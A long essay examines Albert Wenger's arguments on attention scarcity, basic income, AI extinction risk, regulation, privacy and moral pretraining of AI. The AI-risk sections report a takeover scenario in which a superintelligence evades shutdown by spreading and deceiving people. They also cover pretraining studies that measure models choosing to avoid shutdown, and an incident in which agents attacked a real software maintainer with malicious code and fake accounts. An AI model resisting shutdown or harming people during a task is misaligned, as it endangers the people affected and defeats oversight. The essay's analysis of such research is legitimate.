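# Albert Wenger on AI risk, capital and basic income

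## Albert Wenger and the argument of The World After Capital

Albert Wenger is a German-American venture capitalist and a managing partner of Union Square Ventures, a New York firm that invested early in Twitter, Etsy, Twilio, MongoDB and Coinbase. He grew up in Germany, studied economics and computer science at Harvard and took a doctorate in information technology at MIT, where he wrote about how computers affect the organisation of companies. Before joining the firm, he was president of the bookmarking site del.icio.us until its sale to Yahoo. He writes a blog, Continuations, and drafted his book *The World After Capital* in public so that readers could correct it as he went. Drafting it took about ten years, according to a blog post of the same title by Brandon Donnelly (2021).

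Wenger is a venture capitalist, and it is unusual for someone who funds young companies for a living to claim that capital is no longer humanity's main problem and that markets fail at what now matters most. In the *Preface* to The World After Capital, he argues that he is worth hearing on technology because he sees developments through his work with startups before most people understand them. He also expects the book to help him find companies to back, so he has a stake in the future he describes. But he also gives some of his money away. According to Fotografiska Berlin's *Book Launch*, a notice for the German edition, his family foundation supports research and activism on basic income and artificial intelligence, among other causes.

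### From food to attention

Wenger's argument begins with the claim that each great technical advance enlarges the "space of the possible", the range of things humanity could do, both harmful and good. Farming brought epidemics that people caught from their animals. Fossil fuels brought electricity and transport, and then the climate crisis. He gave both examples to Rob Johnson in *The World After Capital*, a podcast from the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET).

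In *Digital Technology*, a chapter of The World After Capital, Wenger gives two reasons for putting computers in the same class as farming and industry. The first is that an extra copy of information costs nothing to make or send, which economists call zero marginal cost. The second is that a computer is a universal machine, able to carry out any computation given enough memory and time, which he thinks includes much of what a brain does. Together, these two properties could give everyone on earth a free medical diagnosis. They also lead to monopolies, because a firm that can serve its next million customers at no extra cost tends to end up with most of the market.

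Wenger told Johnson that each advance changes the binding constraint, the one shortage that holds everything else back. For foragers, the constraint was food. Agriculture made it arable land, industry made it capital, meaning the ability to build machines and railways, and digital technology has now made it attention. Wenger dates the first shift to roughly 10,000 years ago and the second from the eighteenth century to the end of the Second World War. In the first, wandering bands settled down and acquired rulers; in the second, farmers moved to cities and extended families shrank. He thinks the present shift is just as large, and he calls the society he hopes it will lead to the Knowledge Age. In Thought Economics' *Albert Wenger on The World After Capital*, he describes the present as a limbo between two ages.

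A lot hangs on the word "scarce". Economists usually mean that a thing has a price above zero. In *Scarcity*, another chapter of The World After Capital, Wenger objects that ownership alone can produce scarcity of that sort: give the atmosphere to a company that charges for breathing, and air becomes scarce overnight. His own test is need. A thing is scarce when there is less of it than people require to meet their needs. Between scarce and abundant he puts a middle stage, sufficiency. Land is sufficient, since there is enough to house and feed everyone, but building and farming still use up real resources, so it isn't abundant. Digital information is the one thing he sees on a clear path to abundance. (This is why "post-scarcity" fits him badly. In his history one shortage gives way to another.)

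A test of need requires a list of needs, and *Needs*, in The World After Capital, provides one that Wenger expects to revise. It has eleven needs for individuals, ranging from oxygen, water and calories to learning and meaning, and five for societies: reproduction, allocation, motivation, coordination and knowledge. Wants, such as champagne, are separate from needs and have no limit. Wenger also distinguishes needs from the strategies for meeting them. For example, meat is a strategy for meeting the need for calories. Technology can change these strategies radically while the needs stay the same.

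Wenger uses "capital" to mean productive physical capital, such as machines, buildings and infrastructure. Money matters only as a means of getting these built. He imagines a Spanish galleon full of gold in a storm. The sailors have plenty of financial capital, but they need a stronger ship or a better knowledge of the weather. "Sufficient capital" therefore means enough physical capital to meet the needs, though not the wants, of about 8 billion people.

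### Is there enough?

In The World After Capital, Wenger discusses the needs one at a time and collects most of his numbers in the *Appendix*. World steel output is about fifteen times what it was during the Second World War, while population, by his figures, has a little more than tripled. The world had over 220 billion square metres of buildings in 2015, or 30 per person, including offices and factories. The World Bank estimates that basic water, sanitation and hygiene for everyone would cost about $28 billion a year. He also cites the Bank's figures for gross capital formation, which rose from roughly $5 trillion in 1970 to $22 trillion in 2019, adjusted for inflation. Those figures count each year's new investment, so they are only an indirect measure of how much capital the world has.

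Wenger relies most on the example of the American war economy. In 1944 US factories built more than 74,000 combat aircraft, about eight and a half an hour, while car production fell almost to nothing. Americans still had food and clothing, and they got around on public transport. Wenger reasons that if a country can turn half its productive capital to war and still meet its people's needs, much of that capital must have been serving wants. Today's economy has at least ten times as much capital as it did then.

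This is a good argument that rich countries have slack and that a determined government can redirect it quickly. It is much weaker for the world as a whole. Factories can switch from cars to planes, but housing can't be moved, so an average of 30 square metres a head doesn't help people in a city that has built too little. Wenger grants that capital is not yet sufficient everywhere, that data on the world's capital are poor, that his case is not incontrovertible, and that climate change could make capital scarce again. Mexico City's aquifers appear to be drying out, and the city is too far from the sea for desalination to help.

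In Literary Hub's *Albert Wenger on a World After Capital* (2020), the interviewer Andrew Keen challenged Wenger's claim that capital was no longer scarce: "Tell that to a single mother who's struggling to feed her kids". Wenger answered that his claim was about humanity in aggregate, not each individual, and that the problem was the distribution of income and wealth, which policy would have to fix.

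The economist Luigi Zingales and the journalist Bethany McLean pressed the point harder on their Chicago Booth Review podcast, *Capitalisn't* (2022). Zingales said that there is enough land to feed the world, but that this is no consolation to a starving child in Biafra. He was also not sure that there is enough physical capital for everybody if long-lasting healthcare counts as a need. McLean worried about finance. Machines and buildings exist because somebody paid for them in advance, and if the people who control the money also control what gets built, there won't be enough for everyone, however large the total.

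Healthcare is a hard case for Wenger's argument. He treats needs as fixed and expects technology to make them easier to meet, but new medical knowledge also creates new treatments, some of which require expensive machines. MRI scans did not exist in 1950, for example, but a patient with a suspected tumour might now be said to need one. Listing "healing" as a need doesn't settle whether the scan is a need or a want, and the amount of capital that counts as sufficient depends on the answer.

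By Wenger's own definition, showing that capital is "sufficient in total" does not show that it is "no longer scarce". His example of scarcity is people who starve because not enough food has been produced "(or made available)", and the words in parentheses make the definition cover Keen's single mother. If food that exists but never reaches her is scarce, then so is capital that exists but never serves her. The aggregate figures do support a narrower claim, that the size of the world's capital stock is probably not what keeps most hungry people hungry. The economist Amartya Sen's work supports this claim too, since he found that many famines came from a failure to distribute food and not from an absolute lack of it.

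Wenger identifies the new constraint as attention, calling distribution "really an attention scarcity problem", but he skips a step. People may fail to share capital because they haven't thought about it enough, or because those who hold it would rather keep it. He gives plenty of evidence for the second explanation in The World After Capital's *Limits of Capitalism*: politicians who depend on donors, news media owned by capital owners, and nearly $6 billion that the 200 most politically active companies spent on influence over five years. Those companies were paying close attention, so on this evidence power is at least as good a candidate for the binding constraint.

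### What prices cannot do

The argument about attention is stronger, and most of it would hold even if capital were still scarce. In The World After Capital's *Attention*, Wenger defines attention as time plus intentionality, much as velocity is speed plus direction. Two hours with family can mean talking together or looking at separate phones. The supply of attention has a hard limit because days don't get longer and world population is heading for a peak. People also can't redirect past attention, for example by going back to study coronaviruses before the pandemic.

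Attention is scarce by Wenger's test because needs go unmet for lack of it. Societies need to know how to deal with climate change, pandemics and asteroids, and individuals need meaning. On the need for meaning, he cites Gallup surveys in which the US depression rate rose from 10.5 percent in 2015 to 18.3 percent in 2025. His argument depends on people having become depressed because they had given too little thought to their purpose in life. The surveys show growing distress, but they don't show that it has this cause.

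Wenger argues that markets, which did so well at allocating capital, can't be left to allocate attention, because prices depend on information from many buyers and sellers, and for some of the most important uses of attention that information doesn't exist. Large asteroids hit the earth millions of years apart, so there is no record from which a market could price the danger, and very few people are paid to look for them. New knowledge often has no customers yet. The pioneers of flight, for example, had no air travel market to sell to. An online lesson costs nothing to copy, so any charge shuts out people who could have learned from it, but a price of zero leaves its maker unpaid. There is no supply and demand at all for working out one's purpose or for time with one's children.

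Zingales accepted much of this but thought that Wenger had conflated separate problems. He agreed that markets underproduce knowledge, because it is a public good, and that they misprice rare catastrophes. One of his students had studied share prices during the Cuban missile crisis and found that companies with headquarters in likely target cities fell further than others. Investors therefore recognized which places were in danger, but the fall was only 2 or 3 percent even though nuclear war was close. Zingales did not see time with one's children as the same kind of problem. He said that people know what their own time is worth, and that if they spend it badly, the mistake is their own rather than a failure of the market.

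Wenger replied that attention already has a price, the one advertisers pay. YouTube's algorithm optimizes for engagement because engagement is what the company sells, and users facing such systems are not in control of their time "in any meaningful fashion". This is a better argument than the one he was defending, but a different one, because his complaint is now that a price exists and the wrong people pay it. It also suggests a milder remedy, since a market might repair some of the damage if users could buy a filter that worked on their behalf. Zingales himself complained that Twitter and Facebook prevent anyone from selling him one.

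Climate change is also hard to fit into the scheme. Wenger counts its cost among the things without a price, yet he told Thought Economics that governments should charge $200 a tonne for carbon. The two positions are consistent if he means that no market would set such a price on its own. Citizens would first have to decide that the problem matters, and a price could then help address it.

### Two loops and three freedoms

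Wenger argues that most attention is stuck in what he calls the job loop, in which people sell their labour for wages and spend the wages on what other people's labour makes. In *Trapped*, part of The World After Capital, he credits the loop with unprecedented prosperity, because new firms often paid better than old ones and the higher wages bought more goods. He thinks it has since become a vicious circle. A forty-hour job takes 35 percent of a person's waking hours, and advertising draws people into spending that ties them to jobs they hate. The loop can also shrink as easily as it grows, so when a superstore displaces a town's shops, the hairdresser and the mechanic lose customers too. Wenger thinks the loop has been breaking down since the mid-1970s, when US household income went flat while the economy kept growing, and he mainly blames technology.

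Wenger wants attention to move into the knowledge loop, in which people learn something, use it to create something new and share the result for others to learn from. He counts as knowledge anything people can record and pass on, including art and music as well as science, and knowledge is also the basis of the book's humanist ethics. Markets would survive, but he would like economically motivated activity to shrink to perhaps 20 or 30 percent of human attention. On Chicago Booth Review's podcast, he compared this to farming, which once took up some 80 percent and now takes less than a tenth in rich countries.

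Wenger proposes three freedoms to bring this about. Economic freedom comes from a universal basic income, so that nobody has to hold a job to live. Informational freedom means that people control the computers they use. He would require large platforms to let users' own software read and filter the platforms' content, for a fee no higher than what the platforms earn from a user who sees advertisements instead of paying. Psychological freedom comes from personal practices that help people notice where their attention is going and redirect it. In *Informational Freedom*, part of The World After Capital, he explains that each freedom supports the others. A basic income pays for internet access, and people need psychological freedom to use that access for anything worthwhile.

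Zingales doubted that people freed from work would join the knowledge loop. Academic tenure resembles a guaranteed income for thinkers, and universities grant it selectively, partly because they worry that recipients will stop doing research. Plenty of people, he said, prefer video games. Wenger answered that he doesn't need everybody to do great work, only a larger share of people to get the chance. That is a much easier standard to meet, but prizes and research funding, which he also favours, might find the talented few for less money. Zingales suggested looking at how much people contribute in places with generous unemployment insurance, but neither of them had figures.

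Wenger thinks the best objection to a basic income is that it sounds too utopian, and he replies that humanity has already twice changed everything about how it lives. But he told INET's Johnson that both transitions were awful. Farming societies wiped out most of the foragers, and the industrial order was established only after bloody revolutions and two world wars. Neither change came about through prior agreement, which is what he is asking for this time.

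## The risk of extinction and who should control AI

Humanity survived both of those transitions, but with terrible losses. Wenger thinks it might not survive this one, because AI could surpass the people who build it. In 2023, in the third part of *Thinking About AI* on his blog Continuations, he called extinction the biggest and weirdest of AI's risks. He wrote that most people find the idea absurd when they hear it and soon forget it.

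### A non-zero chance of ruin

Wenger takes the argument from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has blogged about the danger for two decades. A superintelligence would pursue its own goals. In many scenarios people would get in the way, so it would set about removing them, and they couldn't stop it because it was a superintelligence. They couldn't unplug it either, because by the time anyone recognised what it was, it would have spread to many computers and built defences there, perhaps by tricking people into building them for some other purpose.

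Wenger doesn't think this is bound to happen. He sees "good chances" that a superintelligence would be benevolent, though he gives no reason for them. He still thinks caution is warranted: "What matters is that there is a non zero likelihood."

That can't be quite right, because almost everything has a non-zero chance of ending in ruin. A new particle accelerator does, and so does holding back on AI. A government strong enough to halt AI might become a permanent tyranny, and a world that never built a superintelligence might one day lack the means to deflect an asteroid. If a non-zero chance were enough, it would count against both building AI and not building it. One question in lecture slides from UC San Diego is whether worry about existential threats follows the logic of Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance that God exists is reason enough to believe, because the reward is infinite.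 Any non-zero probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so the size of the probability doesn't matter.

The rule also fits badly with Wenger's own theory. If attention is scarce, people have to divide it among AI, asteroids, epidemics and the climate. All four pass the rule's test, so to decide how much attention each should get, people need rough probabilities and some idea of how much their efforts would change those probabilities.

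There is still a case for worrying about AI, because the probabilities people give are large. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 20 percent within 20 years, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). Wenger has estimated the chance of superintelligence arriving, not of disaster. He put it at 10 to 15 percent within a year or two, according to the show notes to a January 2025 interview on Andrew Keen's podcast, Keen On America. If only one superintelligence in ten would be ruinous, the risk over two years was still at least 1 percent, thousands of times the chance of a large asteroid strike in the same period. Someone could dispute the one-in-ten figure, but they would then be arguing about how likely ruin is, which is what the argument should be about.

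The two years run out in January 2027, and superintelligence has not arrived. AI now proves conjectures that had been open for years (Jack Clark, in his newsletter Import AI, describes one in quantum computing that dates from 2008), but no system far exceeds people in nearly every field. Even Leopold Aschenbrenner, who runs an investment fund that bets on rapid progress, expects "full-on superintelligence" only in 2028, as Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports. (The fund had just lost 65 percent in a quarter, so he had every reason to keep his investors excited.)

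None of this shows that Wenger was wrong. An event with a 10 to 15 percent chance should fail to happen about seven times in eight, and a single outcome can't show whether 12 percent was a better estimate than 2 percent. His estimate was bold, though. A year later, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave only even odds that AI would match human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI*, although this was a less demanding milestone than Wenger's and had a later deadline.

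### Pausing, stopping and hardening

When Wenger wrote his post, an open letter was asking for a six-month pause in AI research, and Yudkowsky had called in *Time* magazine for a complete shutdown, backed by the threat of force. Wenger was glad that people were ringing alarm bells but thought neither proposal made much sense. Humanity had shown no ability to coordinate against more obvious existential threats, so why would it succeed here? And who would want to give governments that much power over computing, down to the shipment of chips? (In 2025 he added that a halt would need universal values.)

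"No ability" is too strong. Countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and most of them signed the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, lists both precedents among the sceptics' best examples. Slowing AI might also require fewer people to agree than cutting emissions does. A guest on Tom Reed's podcast thinks fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could substantially slow frontier AI development.

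Some of those people now say they want to coordinate. Willison (2026) reports that in July 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort on the pace of AI. Pachocki has since written that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he expects voluntary slowdowns to become common. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, takes this as a sign of agreement at the top of the industry. But Wenger's doubt was about actually coordinating, which is much harder than asking for coordination.

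His worry about government power is harder to test, since it depends on how much power people would accept in exchange for how much safety. The United States already uses some of that power. It began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, and this has not led to general control over computing, but a shutdown would need far more intrusive rules than export restrictions.

As the starting point for his alternative, Wenger accepts that superintelligence will come sooner than people used to think. He wants well-funded efforts to build a benign one, and he wants civilisation to harden itself as if against an alien invasion, his stand-in for every existential threat, including asteroids, runaway epidemics, nuclear war and extreme climate change. His main practical suggestion is to decentralise technology, for example by building many more chip factories, each much smaller than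 today's.

For most of those threats this is sensible. A war or an earthquake that closed a few factories in Taiwan would cause shortages worldwide. But chipmaking is concentrated because big factories are cheaper per chip, and Wenger doesn't explain who would pay for small ones. His proposal might also help a hostile superintelligence. In his own account such a system survives by spreading across many computers, and more chip factories in more places would make it harder to cut off its supply of chips. They would also remove the choke point that governments would use to enforce a slowdown. Wenger might welcome that, since he doesn't want governments to have such control, but it would be a loss if a slowdown turned out to be necessary.

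### Four camps

In November 2023, shortly after President Biden's executive order on AI, Wenger published *AI Safety Between Scylla and Charybdis and an Unpopular Way Forward* on Continuations. Scylla and Charybdis are the two monsters Odysseus has to sail between. For Wenger, one is dismissing the risks of AI and the other is giving governments the power to suppress AI. He finds two camps on each side.

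Marc Andreessen, a fellow venture capitalist, had just published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which argues that people will die if AI is slowed down, because it could prevent many common causes of death. His argument has some historical support. Societies have mostly allowed new technology and dealt with problems as they came up, and Nielsen, who is himself worried about superintelligence, counts thousands of successes for every failure like leaded petrol. Nielsen thinks this approach will keep working in the short term but fail when a technology arrives faster than institutions can adapt. Wenger replies to Andreessen that dismissing risks doesn't make them go away. He cites research suggesting that AI can widen access to dangerous pathogens and that people can cheaply remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

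The e/acc movement, short for "effective accelerationism", accepts the risks as the price of progress towards a post-human future. Wenger calls this the one intellectually consistent position for developing AI at full speed, and quotes the philosopher Nick Land, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future". If minds matter more than the species that has them, a far greater mind might be worth the risk. Wenger answers that he loves humanity and wants to preserve it. This answer is weaker than it looks because he also counts a machine with general intelligence as human, a "neohuman", so humanity by his definition could survive even if every person now alive were dead. He needs the simpler argument that killing billions of people is wrong whoever comes after them, which doesn't depend on what "human" means.

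Others would let companies carry on under fairly mild regulation. Amodei, for example, would start with transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, so that lawmakers can gather evidence before they write stricter rules. This is a reasonable way to avoid bad laws that are hard to repeal, but Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that this gradual approach doesn't fit Amodei's own timeline for dangerous AI. In 2026 Amodei went further and proposed mandatory outside testing for models above a threshold of computing power. A commenter on the forum Hacker News saw this as the leading company using the state to keep competitors out. Wenger shares that suspicion. According to Keen On America, he agreed with US Vice President J.D. Vance's attack on "regulatory capture" in a 2025 speech in Paris, though he disliked the speech's jingoism.

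Wenger worries that this approach concentrates market power, and he doubts that for-profit companies have the right incentives for safety, even OpenAI, which capped its investors' returns at the time. His deepest objection is that rules for companies achieve little if anyone can download an equally capable model. Governments would therefore have to suppress open-weight models too, then control new algorithms and faster chips, and so on. The newsletter writer TheZvi, who wants stricter rules, sees the same problem. He argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no bill can both let everyone publish any open model they like and deal with catastrophic risks.

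Wenger associates the wish to stop everything, at its most extreme, with the anti-technology terrorist Ted Kaczynski, which makes it too easy to reject. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a better version, a plan for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the US and China. Companies in several countries would keep moving towards superintelligence, but would take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year. Wenger would reply that governments could control nuclear bomb research because the field was narrow, whereas AI affects all of computing. For now, though, a treaty would only have to cover the largest training runs, and Wenger himself says that few organisations can afford those. As training gets cheaper, the rules would have to cover more and more people, so his objection is much stronger against a permanent ban than against a slowdown of a few years.

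### Giving up privacy

Wenger proposes a post-privacy society as a way to avoid both dangers. He argued for it at a conference in Berlin in 2018, speaking right after Edward Snowden had defended privacy. He concedes in Continuations' *Getting over Privacy* (2019) that the view is controversial.

Wenger gives two arguments in The World After Capital. One is that people can't have both strong privacy and computers they control. Encryption can protect an X-ray on its way to a doctor, but the doctor has to decrypt it to look at it, and any program on the doctor's computer can then copy it. Preventing this would mean locking down everyone's devices.

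Wenger's other argument is based on entropy. Matter has far more disordered states than ordered ones, so breaking things is easier than making them. One wave can destroy a sandcastle that took hours to build, and modern weapons can instantly kill millions of people who each took twenty years to grow up. Wenger concludes that technology will always increase the power to destroy faster than the power to build. Once anyone can make a deadly virus in a basement, punishing the culprit afterwards is useless, so someone has to notice beforehand.

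The argument from entropy has a gap. The danger depends on how hard an attack is compared with stopping it, not with rebuilding afterwards, and that can change. A wall can protect a sandcastle even if the waves would knock it down faster than anyone could rebuild it. Smallpox killed people for centuries until vaccination eradicated it, although raising a child still took as long as ever.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, bases a programme he calls d/acc on this comparison. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he proposes speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Like Wenger, he distrusts both reckless acceleration and central control, but he counts tools that protect privacy among the defences. However, nobody can promise a defence against every weapon, and simple weapons can be very hard to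 stop, as Nielsen points out with the nuclear bomb.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which addresses this worst case, is that some undiscovered technology would be cheap and easy enough for small groups to make and powerful enough to devastate civilisation. Nobody knows whether such a technology exists, but some people would use it if it did. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and police who raided it after it had made several attacks found enough sarin to kill over four million people, according to a historian whom Nielsen quotes. Bostrom thinks safety in a vulnerable world would require extremely effective preventive policing, the surveillance to support it, and stronger global governance. Wenger accepts the need to watch people but wants the public to do much of the watching. In the small German community where he grew up, neighbours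 checked on anyone who hadn't left the house for a day.

A village is a poor model for this because neighbours can watch a few dozen people they know, but nobody can read the records of eight billion, especially if attention is as scarce as Wenger argues. He therefore wants aligned superintelligences to help detect threats, but whoever runs them would have much of the power he hoped to keep from governments. People who build weapons also hide what they are doing, so making information public by default would expose everyone except them unless inspection were compulsory. Even if someone detected a virus being made in a basement, someone else would still have to use force to stop it.

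Wenger's choice between draconian government and a post-privacy world leaves out narrower controls. Nielsen mentions restricting equipment for biological synthesis and screening viral sequences. These controls require monitoring only a few dangerous purchases. They would stop working if cheap machines let people make everything at home, and Wenger's argument would begin to require general openness only in that case.

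His critics worry most about the harm that openness could do. In *"World After Capital" Summary* (2016), a review of his draft, Upon 2020 asks what he would say to a battered woman, an abused child or a political dissident. Wenger's usual answer is that a basic income would protect people from the consequences of disclosure. That helps someone who might lose a job over a blog post about depression, but it does nothing for a woman whose violent husband can look up her address.

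Wenger says more about dissidents in Continuations' *World After Capital*. He argues that one can't hold privacy constant and only swap a good government for a bad one, because openness also affects how likely a dictatorship is. Public tax records, for example, would show who profits from a change of regime. This is plausible for the records of politicians and the very rich, but much less so for everyone's medical files. He adds that a totalitarian state can make citizens spy on each other with hardly any technology. This is true, but it weakens his argument, because he also offers watchful neighbours as the alternative to state power. He does accept that democracy is a precondition for such openness, because in some countries exposing a person's sexual orientation or political activity can get them killed.

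Wenger also calls privacy a "modern, urban construct". History partly supports this. Third Bit's *Privacy, Power, and the Self* (2026), which draws on the historian Sarah Igo, describes how the private sphere in America has grown in some directions and shrunk in others over the past century, without following a consistent principle. But something modern can still be worth keeping, and Wenger presumably thinks this is true of democracy.

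His advice to protect people instead of data is easier to accept. In *Keen On*, Keen reports that the psychologist Michal Kosinski, interviewed at the same Munich conference as Wenger in January 2025, also thinks that complete privacy may be impossible and that laws should make its loss less dangerous. Data can also be shared without being made public. Plurality's *Association and ⿻ Publics* proposes technology that keeps information within the group it was meant for. Researchers could then study a patient's X-ray without an employer seeing it, which would secure much of the medical benefit Wenger hopes for.

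### Disclosure, access and open weights

Wenger knows that a post-privacy world is a long way off, so in 2023 he proposed first steps. Companies would have to disclose what they trained a model on and what the training cost, and give outside developers access through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. Anyone selling an AI service, such as a therapy app, would have to name the model behind it. For open-weight models, he preferred a temporary, voluntary moratorium on "massively larger more capable models" to any government ban.

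Parts of the disclosure plan have since become law. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and California's AB 2013 has a similar rule for generative AI. Neither requires them to publish the cost of training, although EU regulators can ask for figures on computing power. Under the AI Act, a therapy app generally has to tell its users that they are talking to a machine, but not whose model it uses. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which wasn't on Wenger's list. Wenger mainly wanted to check market power, while lawmakers were more worried about accidents and misuse.

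Neither jurisdiction requires AI companies in general to open their models through an API. Wenger's precedent is banking, where British and EU rules require banks to let the apps a customer chooses access that customer's accounts. AI models are a harder case because a company may withhold a model on the grounds that it is dangerous, and a duty to serve everyone would need an exception for dangerous models. That exception would give companies a strong incentive to call their best models dangerous.

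The moratorium never happened. Wenger thought it had a chance because few organisations could train such large models. He was right about the number, but some of them are Chinese companies competing with American ones, and being few doesn't give rivals a reason to hold back. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recounts that in early 2025 DeepSeek released an open-weight model comparable to OpenAI's. Wenger's emphasis has also changed. In his January 2025 interview with Keen, he argued for open models as a counterweight to a few large companies. Emad Mostaque, who signed the 2023 pause letter, combines fear of AI with support for open models even more starkly. He told Shapira that he puts the chance of doom at 50 percent and wants to give everyone open-source AI.

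Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months to a year and a half, depending on the measure. This short lag supports Wenger's objection to regulating companies alone, since people could download something similar within a year and a half even if closed models were under strict rules. It also makes his voluntary alternative look weak. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the industry expects open-weight models with dangerous hacking abilities within a year. A moratorium would have to start before such a model comes out, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

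## Giving AI a moral core

In a 2023 post on Continuations, Wenger rejected a moratorium on AI, which he thought would only delay superintelligence. He cared more about what kind of superintelligence would eventually arrive. He wrote that only governments could easily command the resources to build a benign one, though some of the richest people and companies might also make a difference.

Wenger proposes reversing the order in which developers train AI. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Later they have people judge the model's answers and adjust it to give answers that people prefer, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Wenger finds it "absurd" to expect a good outcome from this. He compares it to letting a child grow up without moral guidance and then expecting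 a well-behaved adult because someone occasionally pointed out a mistake. He would train the model first on a large corpus of moral reasoning, as its core, and only afterwards on the rest of the world's output. Existing models could help write the corpus.

The comparison is only half right, because the web contains plenty of moral guidance. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models have separate internal representations of five kinds of moral concern after ordinary pretraining, and that later training rewires this structure but doesn't create it. A pretrained model is more like a child who has heard many moral opinions but never learned which ones to hold, which may also be a bad upbringing. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) objects to this kind of training in much the same terms as Wenger, including the comparison to a child, and proposes designing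 the training data around chosen values from the start of training.

### Does early training work?

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. In one version, about 1 percent of the text consisted of synthetic documents, from news articles to science fiction, about AI systems that behave well when the stakes are high. The researchers asked each model to choose between two actions, one of which was misaligned but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained with the added documents. Removing most discussion of AI from the training text lowered the rate only to 31 percent. On questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents, the added text still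 cut the rate from 40 to 6 percent, so the model hadn't simply memorised the answers.

The effect also survived the usual later training, which supports Wenger's argument. But the documents were mostly about AI behaving well, which is much narrower than moral reasoning in general, and adding them only during the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. If that is generally true, developers can improve a nearly finished model instead of starting again.

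In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to Wenger's proposal and found that starting early matters more. They wrote a set of principles for the model, called a constitution, and had another AI write short first-person reflections that judged passages from about a tenth of the training documents by those principles. The reflections added only about half a percent to the text. Their larger model had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 500 billion tokens. They trained one version on the reflections throughout pretraining and another on them only near the end.

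The researchers then tested the models on moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and has to decide whether to report them. The version trained early did 19 percentage points better than the one trained late, but in a smaller model with less training the gap was only about 4 points. The models trained early also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among their priorities, while the others favored learning and creativity. Late training was at least as good for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

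The two studies may differ on timing because Tice and colleagues' documents were closer to their test questions, so a model could learn from them quickly. Neither study tested Wenger's proposal to train on the moral text first; both mixed it with the other training data. Neural networks tend to forget what they learn early if later training doesn't repeat it, so a model trained on a moral corpus and then on the whole web might retain little of the moral text. Spreading that text throughout training would probably work better.

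A larger problem is that both studies measured which option a model picks in a written question, and a model may behave differently when carrying out a task. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents' hacking abilities, with open internet access and some safety filters off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and found that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In October, AISI published the results of replaying the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real person uninvolved in the test didn't make it attack less often, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

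Wenger could blame this on correcting models after the fact. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) would partly support him, since it argues that standard alignment training rewards models for invoking universal principles whether or not they have adopted them. But Mythos 5 could evidently recognise the harm, so more moral reasoning might only have helped it describe its wrongdoing better. To find out, someone would need to put a model with early moral training into a situation like AISI's and watch what it does.

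OpenAI has moved some way towards Wenger's emphasis on reasoning. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which revises its public description of how its models should behave, the company said it was exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter. It argued that more capable models need judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Wenger also thinks judgement is needed where rules fall short. In Continuations' *Universal Moral Core Principle 1*, he accepts lying to a dictator's officer to protect a scientist but not falsifying research data, a distinction that a flat rule against lying would miss.

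### Values from the existence of knowledge

Deciding what the corpus should contain is harder than writing it. Wenger wants it to teach universal values, ones that all humans and all artificial intelligences could and should embrace. He tries to derive them from the existence of recorded knowledge. He first did this in The World After Capital's *Humanism* and has developed the argument since 2025 in Continuations' *Philosophy Mondays*, a series of blog posts. It goes roughly like this:

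1. Universal values need an objective basis that applies to all humans.
2. God, consciousness and emotions won't do. Nobody has objective evidence of a god, nobody has a good account of consciousness, and other mammals have emotions but have not developed values.
3. Humans have knowledge, and no other species on earth does.
4. Knowledge gives humans great power.
5. Great power brings great responsibility.
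6. So humans are responsible for those their power affects, including other species, and should protect the critical inquiry through which knowledge improves.

The third and fourth premises are facts, or close to it, but the fifth is a value, which Wenger credits to Spider-Man. Someone who believes that might makes right can accept every fact on the list and still reject the conclusion. This is David Hume's objection that no statement about what is can establish what ought to be.

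The second premise also has a problem. Wenger needs a basis that all humans share, and all humans have emotions. Other mammals have emotions too, but that would rule out emotions only if the basis had to be unique to humans, which the first premise doesn't require. Wenger also expects machines to have knowledge, so knowledge wouldn't be unique to humans for long either.

He takes up Hume in another *Philosophy Mondays* post. Death is what mathematicians call an absorbing state, one that nothing ever leaves. Societies whose morals steer them away from such states will tend to last longer, just as gamblers who avoid ruin stay in the game. This could explain why some moral rules survive, but slavery survived for thousands of years and was still wrong. Wenger sees the difficulty and admits that he has not yet shown why lasting longer should matter morally. The post answers that knowledge grounds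 values and takes time to accumulate, so people ought to avoid whatever would cut it short. That answer begins by assuming that knowledge grounds values, which is the point in dispute. (Wenger discloses that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote this paragraph.)

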